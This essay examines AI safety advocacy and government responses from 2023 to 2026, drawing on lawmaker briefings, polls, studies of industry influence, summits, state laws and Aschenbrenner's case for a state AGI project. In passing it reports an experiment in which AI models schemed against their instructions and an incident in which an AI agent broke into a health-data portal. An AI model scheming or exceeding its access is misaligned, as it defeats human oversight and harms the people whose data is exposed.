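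García Martínez also remembers these warnings. She says that when she first showed the statement to several MPs and staffers, they told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and she sometimes believed them. This is the best evidence for Alfour's view, because people who knew Parliament well made a definite prediction that turned out to be wrong.

The most persistent critic among the essay's readers found that only 35 of the 112 legislators were members of the House of Commons, which has 650. The rest sat in the House of Lords or the devolved legislatures. That same month, 33 MPs had signed a motion about chatbots that pose as friends or therapists, so ControlAI's total might reflect little more than a general dislike of AI. The critic then looked up five of the MPs. One had given a speech on superintelligence, but for the other four he found either nothing about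 AI or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and the climate effects of data centers.

Another reader said it might be easy to persuade legislators to sign a vague statement but very hard to persuade them to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Alfour replied that he wanted to build a series of increasingly difficult public actions. That plan is reasonable, but it has to be judged by the later steps.

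*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports one of those steps. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support a ban on superintelligence and seek an international agreement. They were backing a bill drafted by ControlAI, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The government declined to support the bill. The request went much further than the original statement, which had 93 supporters at Westminster in May. The two lists may not overlap much, but a vague dislike of chatbots is unlikely to explain 70 signatures on a request for a ban.

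Alfour was less convincing about everyone else's motives. He told readers who instinctively objected to consider why they were looking for reasons to discount the evidence, a reply that could be used against any critic, right or wrong. He also treated research groups and government testing institutes as examples of avoidance, although his own organization's briefings rely on their work. García Martínez shows lawmakers an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, in which models schemed against their instructions. The MP whose speech the critic found had also cited Apollo's experiments.

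### Advisory work that nobody sees

In mid-2026 a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, defended a quieter approach, writing that about 70 percent of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters to individual policymakers. At first he had pressed his urgent message at every meeting, whatever the other person needed, which he called "bazooka mode." He then learned to ask what an official was working on that month and to help with it, even if it had little to do with catastrophe. Weeks or months later, the official might call with a question closer to the co-founder's real concern and be more inclined to trust his answer.

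He thought the right method depended on the country. British ministers come from Parliament, so briefing hundreds of MPs can put pressure on the government, and one bad meeting does little damage. By his account, the EU had already made the main AI law that applied in France, and the French executive made most of the remaining decisions. Perhaps only three or four officials mattered there, and they all knew each other, so a clumsy visitor could lose access to all of them.

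His example of success was a set of questions that the G7 countries ask AI companies to answer publicly. CeSIA helped add one about protecting whistleblowers and another about the point at which a system's risks become unreasonable. These are small gains, but he argued that campaigners who ask only for a moratorium often neglect measures that take little effort and might pass.

Records of ministers' meetings support his view that the executive matters, at least to companies. lgonza counted more than 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. In the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Backbench MPs were available to ControlAI partly because its opponents were focused on ministers. The count also supports the argument some people made in 2023 that if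 safety organizations stayed silent, companies would frame the issue, since companies still did most of the talking to ministers after those organizations began speaking up.

Hardly anyone can tell whether private advice is any good. A colleague in the French field pointed out that a poor private memo gets no public criticism, so no one corrects its author, and that trusted advisers have a reason to avoid awkward subjects. CeSIA's co-founder agreed that an adviser must eventually say what he believes or become a sycophant. He measures his own success by how often official documents adopt his recommendations. Alfour objected that this measure rewards advice officials already found acceptable, and the objection seems right.

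The two men disagree less than Alfour's talk of a spectre suggests. Both think most policymakers have never heard of catastrophic risks from AI and should. CeSIA's co-founder wanted both kinds of work and said that, with a larger staff, he would assign a third of it to briefings like ControlAI's. But giving quiet advice can become a permanent reason to postpone the subject of AGI, as Wasil found in Washington. Outsiders can't distinguish an adviser who keeps postponing it from one who is waiting for the right moment.

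### How far this answers the fear of ridicule

All these accounts leave out the people who never replied. A legislator who thinks extinction from AI is absurd can delete the email, and that refusal does not appear in Wasil's impressions or ControlAI's success rates. Those who did agree to meet were polite, and Wasil and García Martínez both warned that their hosts would never call a meeting a waste of time. Both looked for signs of interest that took more effort, such as introductions to colleagues. Two of Wasil's introductions were to members of Congress.

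Nobody compared the lawmakers who had briefings with similar ones who did not. AI was in the news throughout, and García Martínez thought that deepfakes and the speed of progress had helped her campaign, so some signatories might have reached the same view without her. Almost everyone who reported these meetings had an organization to promote. Wasil had less to gain than the others, though he used his account to recommend donations to the Center for AI Policy, which a friend was running.

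Even so, these reports contain very little of the feared ridicule. If extinction had still been a laughable subject in the summer of 2023, some of Wasil's 50 to 70 meetings should have gone badly enough for him to notice. Courtesy can't explain the British signatures, because a politician who expected mockery could have thanked ControlAI for the briefing and declined to sign. By 2025, a minority of legislators plainly thought the subject safe enough to put their names to.

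Wasil's meetings came after GPT-4 and the pause letter, and by the time García Martínez started, a British prime minister had already quoted the extinction statement in a speech. Nobody ran a comparable set of meetings in 2021, so these reports don't show that people who kept quiet before ChatGPT had misjudged their audience.

The meetings also provide little evidence about the older and more serious fear, that officials would hear about AI's power and want more of it. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads ControlAI's effort to have superintelligence recognized as a security threat. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, she complained in July 2026 that Britain was being left behind in AI development. She would count significant investment in Britain's own AI as part of success, along with official recognition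 of the threat. A country can build ordinary AI and still ban superintelligence, and Berger also wanted global regulation. But people who kept quiet before 2023 had worried about just this kind of request for investment, and Berger is one of the campaign's strongest supporters.

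## Polls, news coverage and interview studies as tests of the reasons

Most of the people who described private meetings with legislators wanted those meetings to look worthwhile. Pollsters and academics usually have less at stake. Their work helps test two of the reasons the organizations gave for speaking openly: that AGI was already getting attention, and that silence would let companies frame the issue. It also tests the complaint by the organizations' critics that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing.

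### Attention to chatbots and attention to AGI

Few pollsters asked the same question about AI before and after the spring of 2023. Our World in Data (2026) lists two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources that show trends. Only one of the two surveys, on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, covers a topic close to AGI.

Pew Research Center (2026) tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes Americans more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. By August 2023 it was 52 percent, and it has hardly moved since. Almost all of the increase happened in those last eight months, which included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement and the first Senate hearings.

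But people can worry about AI in daily life, or pay attention to chatbots, without thinking about AGI. In March 2023 Pew found that 58 percent of American adults had heard of ChatGPT and 14 percent had tried it. This shows that many people knew of the product, but not that they saw it as a step toward something more dangerous.

Poll questions about human survival are more relevant, and they suggest that many people were already worried. In Monmouth University polls, the share of people who feared that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44 percent in 2015 to 55 percent in January 2023, before GPT-4 and the open letters. When the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, it cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, and called this "growing public sentiment". Reuters and Ipsos had taken that poll in mid-May,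 after the pause letter and Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article had been in the news for weeks. So the figure may partly reflect the field's own warnings, and a single poll can't show growth. Other pollsters got lower numbers that year. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity.

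| Date | Pollster | Subject of the question | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Monmouth | Human existence | 44% |
| November 2021 | Pew | AI in daily life | 37% |
| December 2022 | Pew | AI in daily life | 38% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth | Human existence | 55% |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | Humanity's future | 61% |
| 2023 | YouGov | End of humanity | 42% of liberals, 45% of conservatives |
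| August 2023 | Pew | AI in daily life | 52% |
| June 2026 | Pew | AI in daily life | 52% |

Each of the survival questions also suggests the danger to the respondent. Someone who has never thought about extinction can still say it sounds worrying, and 44 percent did so in 2015, when hardly any politician would discuss the subject. What people bring up without prompting is a better measure of salience. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* describes a 2021 survey in which people explained their worries in their own words. Fewer than one in ten of the more concerned group mentioned AI becoming too powerful or outsmarting people. Jobs and privacy came up more often.

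Google searches for extinction risk from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023, several months after ChatGPT's release, and later fell back. Mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 49 countries also rose, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, according to Stanford's AI Index, but that count doesn't separate mentions of AGI from mentions of chatbots or deepfakes.

The evidence on what politicians said about extinction is patchier. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic paper on existential risk, notes that the question had by then come up in the White House, in Downing Street and at the president's lectern in the European Parliament, but Fortune (2026) wrote that the subject had been largely absent from the US Senate floor for years. Both accounts can be true, since a few leaders can raise a subject that most of their colleagues ignore. Senators did discuss extinction in 2023, but in a subcommittee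 hearing and a closed forum, not on the floor.

ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers partly support Alfour's claim that most policymakers have never heard of AGI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of British and American opinion research, found that awareness was also uneven among the public but was rising as people knowingly used AI tools for the first time.

Public worry is not relevant to the old fear of starting a race. In the earlier worked example, that fear depended on the chance that officials would notice AGI's strategic value without help. These polls didn't cover officials, and nobody has a good estimate of that chance. Security officials may have noticed earlier than others, since the State Department commissioned its study of advanced AI around the time ChatGPT came out. For everyone else, the organizations' claim that AGI was already salient was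 only partly right, and it became more accurate as they repeated their warnings.

### Whether the chatbots or the warnings changed opinion

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (September 2025), Bagiński and Buteau argued that people who had joined AI companies to make them safer, but would privately prefer a ban on AGI, should say so publicly. The discussion that followed became an argument about what had happened in Washington in 2023.

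A researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind supported the post. The researcher said that few people in an organization act on their own beliefs about what is safe to say, because almost everyone is watching everyone else. A few people who speak honestly can therefore change a lot. The researcher also argued that quiet influence from the inside achieves little in the long run and may strengthen the taboo. The researcher thought something like this had happened in Washington, where a large shift in the Overton window after ChatGPT "swept away" the insiders' approach.

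Another participant, who was skeptical, asked what that meant and pointed out that the example seemed to support a different conclusion. ChatGPT let anyone see what AI could do. If that changed people's minds, groups respond to visible evidence, and the episode doesn't show anything about courage. The skeptic would have been more impressed if the pause letter or the extinction statement had changed the conversation. Even then, the letters might have worked simply because policymakers learned from them that many experts were worried. The skeptic admired the extinction statement and believed it had a good deal of impact, but didn't know how much.

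A safety researcher at Google DeepMind doubted that more lab employees speaking out would add much after Geoffrey Hinton had already done so, and guessed that fewer than 50 employees out of thousands would join in. The reply was that a dozen respected people inside one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Several elected officials had apparently noticed that the labs warned of danger but never asked governments to shut down every lab, including their own.

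GPT-4, the pause letter and the TIME article all came out within about two weeks in 2023, so Pew's surveys, eight months apart, can't separate their effects. The search data are slightly more helpful. Searches rose in spring 2023, when the warnings appeared, rather than in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that an impressive chatbot alone wasn't enough to make people think about extinction. But GPT-4 was a much stronger model and may have caused the rise.

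To separate the effect of warnings from that of events, it would help to find warnings that came without a new model, and new models or incidents that came without a warning. *What should the EA community be doing now* (Leong, 2026) describes a possible example of an incident without a warning, the "OpenAI Hugging Face hack" of July 2026. Leong thought it had opened the Overton window wide, and remarked that the opening after ChatGPT had not lasted. One reader agreed, citing only the fact that it was the first AI development his mother had heard of. According to Fortune, when Hinton left Google in May 2023, most people were still astonished by AI and there was no public backlash he could draw on, so his warning had to persuade people by itself. By September 2026, a similar warning could spread to a public already angry about data centers. On that account, warnings and events depend on each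 other, so it makes little sense to credit the change to only one of them.

A better test would be an experiment. Researchers could randomly show congressional staff a demonstration of a new model, a signed list of worried experts, both, or neither, and some weeks later ask them an open-ended question about what worried them about AI. Another group could see the same expert opinion as an anonymous survey result. If the anonymous result moved people as much as the signed list, then the letters had worked by supplying information, and the experts didn't need to sign them publicly. Researchers could also learn something with less work by counting weekly mentions of extinction in speeches and committee transcripts and noting what each politician cited.

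On present evidence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably did most to get politicians interested in AI, and the letters did more to get them talking about extinction. Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement, and ordinary chatbot output would not have led him to compare AI to nuclear war. This conclusion is still weaker than the claim that brave statements shift opinion by themselves. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that the field had become too attached to the idea of the Overton window, arguing that a radical proposal can make its allies look unreasonable and that effective groups in Washington seemed to prefer small wins. The commenter knew of no systematic evidence either way.

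### Whether extinction warnings displace present harms

A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the underlying assumption that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

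Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short lead texts. One group saw only stories about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

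| Effect of reading the extinction headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Both results in the top row and the +0.18 beneath it remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses (they had registered 69 in advance). The other results might be due to chance. The −0.42, the only result that favors the critics, narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after correction, and the larger study 3 found no such drop. People in study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it, regardless of what they had read.

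A few headlines about extinction made people slightly more worried about extinction and didn't reliably make them less worried about anything else. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take surveys, so their overall level of worry may not match the general public's. This matters much less for the comparison between groups, because researchers assigned people to them at random.

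The bigger limitation is that respondents can give every danger a ten on a rating scale, while the ministers, editors and funders the critics mostly worried about have to choose among dangers. What those people did in 2023 only partly supports the critics. President Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and electoral interference. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The Bletchley Park summit fits the complaint better, since three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to extinction and one covered democracy, rights and fairness together.

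An analysis of Google search data, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who works in AI governance, also found little sign that interest in extinction risk displaced interest in other AI concerns. When interest in extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in AI and copyright fell by about 0.3 and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The author said the causal model was probably wrong because it left out factors that could have driven both kinds of search.

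The AI Security Institute decided in 2025 to stop focusing on bias. This is weak evidence that the 2023 warnings about extinction drew attention away from bias, because ministers in 2025 cared more about economic growth and security than about the risk of extinction.

### Who was framing AI for officials

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, soon after the last Senate forums. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and a foundation, and the researchers approached nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose models. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence policy. They named lobbying and other advocacy in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in 10.

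The experts said companies told officials that regulation would mean losing an "AI arms race" with China, that safety was at odds with innovation, or that open-source models were too valuable to the economy to restrict. Companies also steered discussions into technical detail, where they knew more than anyone else in the room. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

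These findings fit the argument that if safety organizations had stayed silent, industry would have framed the issue, but the evidence has weaknesses. The interviewers showed people a table of possible kinds of influence and asked which ones mattered, which is easier than naming some unprompted. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, whose AI work Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. Most interviewees were worried about how much influence industry had and where it might lead, but did not think companies had captured American AI policy.

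Counts of lobbyists and meetings depend less on anyone's opinion. Wei and colleagues cite findings that the number of Washington lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023 and that 85 percent of them had industry clients. Industry also accounted for 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year.

Journalists relied on companies too. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,000 articles in which none of the 25 most quoted sources was a civil society figure or organization. In another study, 67 percent of the New York Times's quotations on AI came from technology company representatives and 6 percent from civil society. Safety organizations must have had a small share of either audience even after they began speaking, because they shared the remainder with unions, universities and civil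 rights groups.

Attendance at Chuck Schumer's Insight Forums is harder to interpret. The heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the first one, as did union and civil rights leaders. Microsoft, which had recently hired Schumer's top aide as a policy executive, was the only company with two representatives there. Max Tegmark and Malo Bourgon attended later forums. A tally of companies against nonprofits among the 150 or so participants would depend on how one classified professors such as Yoshua Bengio and think tanks that take corporate money, and it wouldn't show how much each participant spoke.

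Birhane and colleagues examined 100 news articles to see what companies and their allies argued. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared with each other, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They recorded 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, such as lobbying, disregarding existing laws, or officials repeating an industry's position. In 49 articles they also found a narrative that justified this behavior. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including the "AI race", came next, and none of the 11 recurring narratives was about extinction.

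The coding involved a lot of judgment. Two people read each article, and before they discussed their answers, their lists of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 of the 100 articles and had no overlap for 35. The researchers were also looking for arguments against regulation, so they might have missed a company that warned of extinction in order to get favorable rules. The Reuters sample starts in October 2023, too late to include coverage of Sam Altman's testimony or the extinction statement when they were news.

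That gap matters because some critics think the safety organizations helped the companies. One version of this argument, published in Undark, is that a company gives up far less by warning about a hypothetical threat than by fixing harm it is already causing. The AI Now Institute recalls that companies spent 2023 insisting they were extremely worried about safety and in favor of regulation, then dropped that position when power in Washington shifted toward deregulation. If so, extinction warnings were useful to the companies for about a year. The extinction statement probably made their executives look more responsible by listing them beside Hinton and Bengio.

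The later change of message counts against the critics' view, though, because the leading companies would have had no obvious reason to stop promoting fear of extinction if it had been the best way to keep out competitors. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed companies using regulation to limit competition, and one of those thought it "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the interviewees feared that rules would be weak or that there would be none.

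The critics have a better case on voluntary commitments. Some of the experts worried that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and the companies' promises at the White House had set the agenda for regulation before legislators could. METR had promoted scaling policies while warning that voluntary commitments were not enough, but a company can cite the policy and leave out the warning. The safety organizations may also have strengthened the national-interest argument by telling officials how powerful AGI would be. Companies had plenty of reason to make that argument anyway, and none of these studies can separate the two influences.

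### Opinion in late 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Dario Amodei's 2023 advice to the Senate to start with misuse was thus closer to what the public fears than MIRI's message is. Only 24 percent had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

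Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. He rightly left out opt-in polls. One such poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew's random sample found 3 percent. Roser takes the Quinnipiac result to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair reading if "could" means only that it is possible. The pollsters asked whether AI "could potentially" do so, and someone who puts the odds at one in a thousand might reasonably be concerned.

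Alarm about AI did not grow steadily in every poll. Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes had improved for two years before worsening in 2026. The alarm of 2023 therefore partly wore off in at least one survey, as a limited policy window would suggest. In 2026, nearly four in ten Americans said AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent the year before, according to Semafor. By October 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

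The parties may also be moving apart, as Akash Wasil feared in 2023. In YouGov's polls, the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov uses a panel that people join voluntarily, so its exact figures should be read with some caution. Pew, which uses a random sample, found a smaller gap on AI in general, with 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans more concerned than excited.

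Public opinion of AI is different outside the United States. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. People can like the AI they use and still fear AGI, but an American government seeking a worldwide halt would be asking countries where AI is fairly popular to agree to it.

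## What governments did with the attention, 2024 to 2026

The American government has not asked for a worldwide halt. In 2023, Akash Wasil and Ian Hogarth thought the policy window might soon close, which was a reason to hurry. Defenders of the discretion norm had feared that states would grasp how valuable AGI could be and race to build it. Both expectations have partly come true, but it is much easier to show what governments did than who persuaded them.

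### From Bletchley to Paris

The names of the summits reflect the change of tone. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he was there to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the same week.

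Elections explain much of this. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order, and Britain's new Labour ministers wanted economic growth. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, written in late 2025, counted the order, the British institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act among the successes of people who worked quietly inside government. It called those successes fragile because Trump had revoked the order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

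Other governments had also changed their priorities. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?*, the host recalls joining a thirty-member Canadian task force on AI strategy where four members, including the host, focused on safety and the rest were there to talk about growth.

The AI industry had also become better organized. In August 2025 a network of political committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored its "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who didn't. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

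Hogarth had expected the window to last "through 2023". He was right that it would be short, but in Washington it stayed at least partly open until Trump took office in January 2025.

### Leicht on the loss of neutral standing

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued after the Paris summit that safety advocates had lost not only an election but also the influence they had gained by explaining AI to politicians. In his account, politicians in 2023 knew they were ignorant about AI and wanted someone to explain it. Good explanations were scarce, so the experts who supplied them could add their own cautious conclusions. His main example is Rishi Sunak, whose repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates he credits for both the British institute and the Bletchley summit. By 2025 politicians knew more about AI and overestimated their knowledge, so few wanted an introduction.

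They could also find out in one search which side an expert advising them had taken on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models. The lobbying arm of CAIS co-sponsored the bill in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after a bitter public fight. Many Republicans had also come to see AI safety as a kind of Biden-era technology regulation. Experts who might have seemed neutral in 2023 now looked like lobbyists.

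If Leicht is right, the window closed partly because officials were paying more attention to AI. That complicates the argument that this attention made it safe and useful to speak. Officials who already have opinions about AI are less likely to first hear of AGI from a safety organization, but they are also harder to influence.

Leicht relied mostly on his own observation. Other accounts suggest he was right about national leaders but less so about ordinary legislators. ControlAI and the Center for AI Policy kept meeting legislators and staff who knew little about AI, so advocates could still make many first impressions, though mainly on people with little power.

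He also doubted that safety advocates could recover by calling their work "security", because people would soon notice that the head of AI security was asking for the same things as the former head of AI safety. He wanted advocates to decide which of their 2023 proposals to give up, and asked whether their old worry about race dynamics was compatible with the new label.

A reader of his essay cited as a precedent the American scientists who campaigned for a nuclear test ban in the 1950s. They found that they had to support the nuclear deterrent to influence policy. Their scientific authority then became a weakness, because scientists with equal credentials disputed their case before Congress. Something similar had already happened at the Senate's eighth AI forum, where Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio gave senators conflicting advice.

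### How the debate reopened in 2026

Leicht advised the AI safety field to stay out of most fights over state laws. He thought these fights would achieve little and that opponents would blame safety advocates for every clumsy provision. State legislators kept pursuing AI laws even after December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, also wrote this less demanding bill. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).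 Illinois went further in July 2026. Its law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The debate in Washington moved on to what a federal law should say. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to show, because the warning signs may be ambiguous until late. The bill would also have overridden some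 state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive and the safety organizations gave the Senate mostly the same message, that officials should take extreme risks seriously. By 2026 they disagreed over who should have to prove what. Advocates also had state laws to defend, which put them in a stronger position than if they had all followed Leicht's advice.

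International agreement recovered less. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, did not sign the Paris Call.

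Incidents probably did much to revive official interest. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But the laws that the governors of California and New York signed in 2025 came from legislators and advocates who had kept working after the opportunity in Washington had passed, rather than from incidents.

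The prediction that the window would close was therefore right about the White House, but 2023 was not the last chance. The later efforts have so far also produced stronger rules. The Bletchley declaration wasn't binding, and Biden's reporting requirements lasted less than 15 months, whereas the three state laws impose legal duties that a new president can't simply revoke. Early work may still have helped, since SB 53 grew out of a bill that a safety organization sponsored in 2024.

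### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the clearest public argument for treating AGI as a contest between states, in a 165-page essay on what he expected over the next decade. He had close ties to the AI safety field. He had worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that supported AI safety, and on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than people. His earlier writing had circulated among people who worked on AI safety, according to Fortune (2025).

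In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that the computing power used in training was growing by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year, and that better algorithms contributed as much again. Together they multiply effective computing power by ten each year, or by 10,000 over four years. He also expected gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools and work for longer. He thought the result would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a clever high school student.

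Aschenbrenner then predicted that hundreds of millions of copies of such a system would do AI research, compressing a decade of progress into a year or less and producing superintelligence, which would give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage. He thought the leading labs were practically handing their secrets to China, and that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted him calling superintelligence "the United States' most important national defense project".

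Aschenbrenner also wrote that nobody knew how to reliably control AI systems much smarter than people, and that failure "could easily be catastrophic". He therefore conveyed both parts of the message that Holden Karnofsky had worried about in 2023, that AI is powerful and that it is dangerous. But a reader who accepted his account of China could conclude that the danger was a reason to build such systems before China did, and to build them carefully. Critics objected that his prediction of a government project was also an argument for one, and might help bring it about.

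In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Trent Kannegieter warned that "selling false existential stakes to national security interests is dangerous", because leaders who think that a few years will decide their country's survival can justify almost anything. He compared this with the domino theory, the Cold War idea that one country's fall to communism would topple its neighbors, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam. Much of his article argued that AGI by 2027 was unlikely because language models could not reason, an argument that progress since then has badly weakened. His warning about frightened officials does not depend on that argument, although shorter timelines make it harder to call the stakes false.

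Aschenbrenner had also begun raising money for an investment fund based on his forecasts, and by October 2025 it was worth about $1.5 billion. The fund gave him a financial interest in persuading people, but it doesn't show that he was insincere, since he was betting on his own forecasts.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

Five months after the essay, a government commission that advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China proposed almost what he had predicted. The first of 32 recommendations in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

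The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority under the rules for which orders contractors must fill first. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are different standards, so it isn't clear what would count as finishing the project.

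There was little evidence of a race. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The full report, nearly 800 pages long, mentioned AGI only in its recommendations and offered no evidence for his claim. The recommendations included an investigation into the safety testing of imported consumer products and medical devices, but nothing about making AGI safe.

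Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, has said he proposed the idea. He told Axios (2025) that he had urged colleagues to assume China might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. This reasoning can justify a race whatever the evidence shows, because a lack of evidence about China becomes another reason to hurry. The Washington Times (2024) quoted his view that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got there first.

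Axios asked Kuiken whether he took seriously the concern that people could lose control of AGI. He answered that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to confront. He spoke to which government should control AGI rather than whether any government could.

Kuiken had been Chuck Schumer's national security adviser and had helped set up and manage the AI Insight Forums, according to UC San Diego's *Mike Kuiken*. He later joined an advisory council at Anthropic, as the Truman Center's *Mike Kuiken* notes. Because of his work on the forums, he had probably heard more about loss of control than most people in Washington, and he still proposed a race. This is about the best example of what the discretion norm was meant to prevent.

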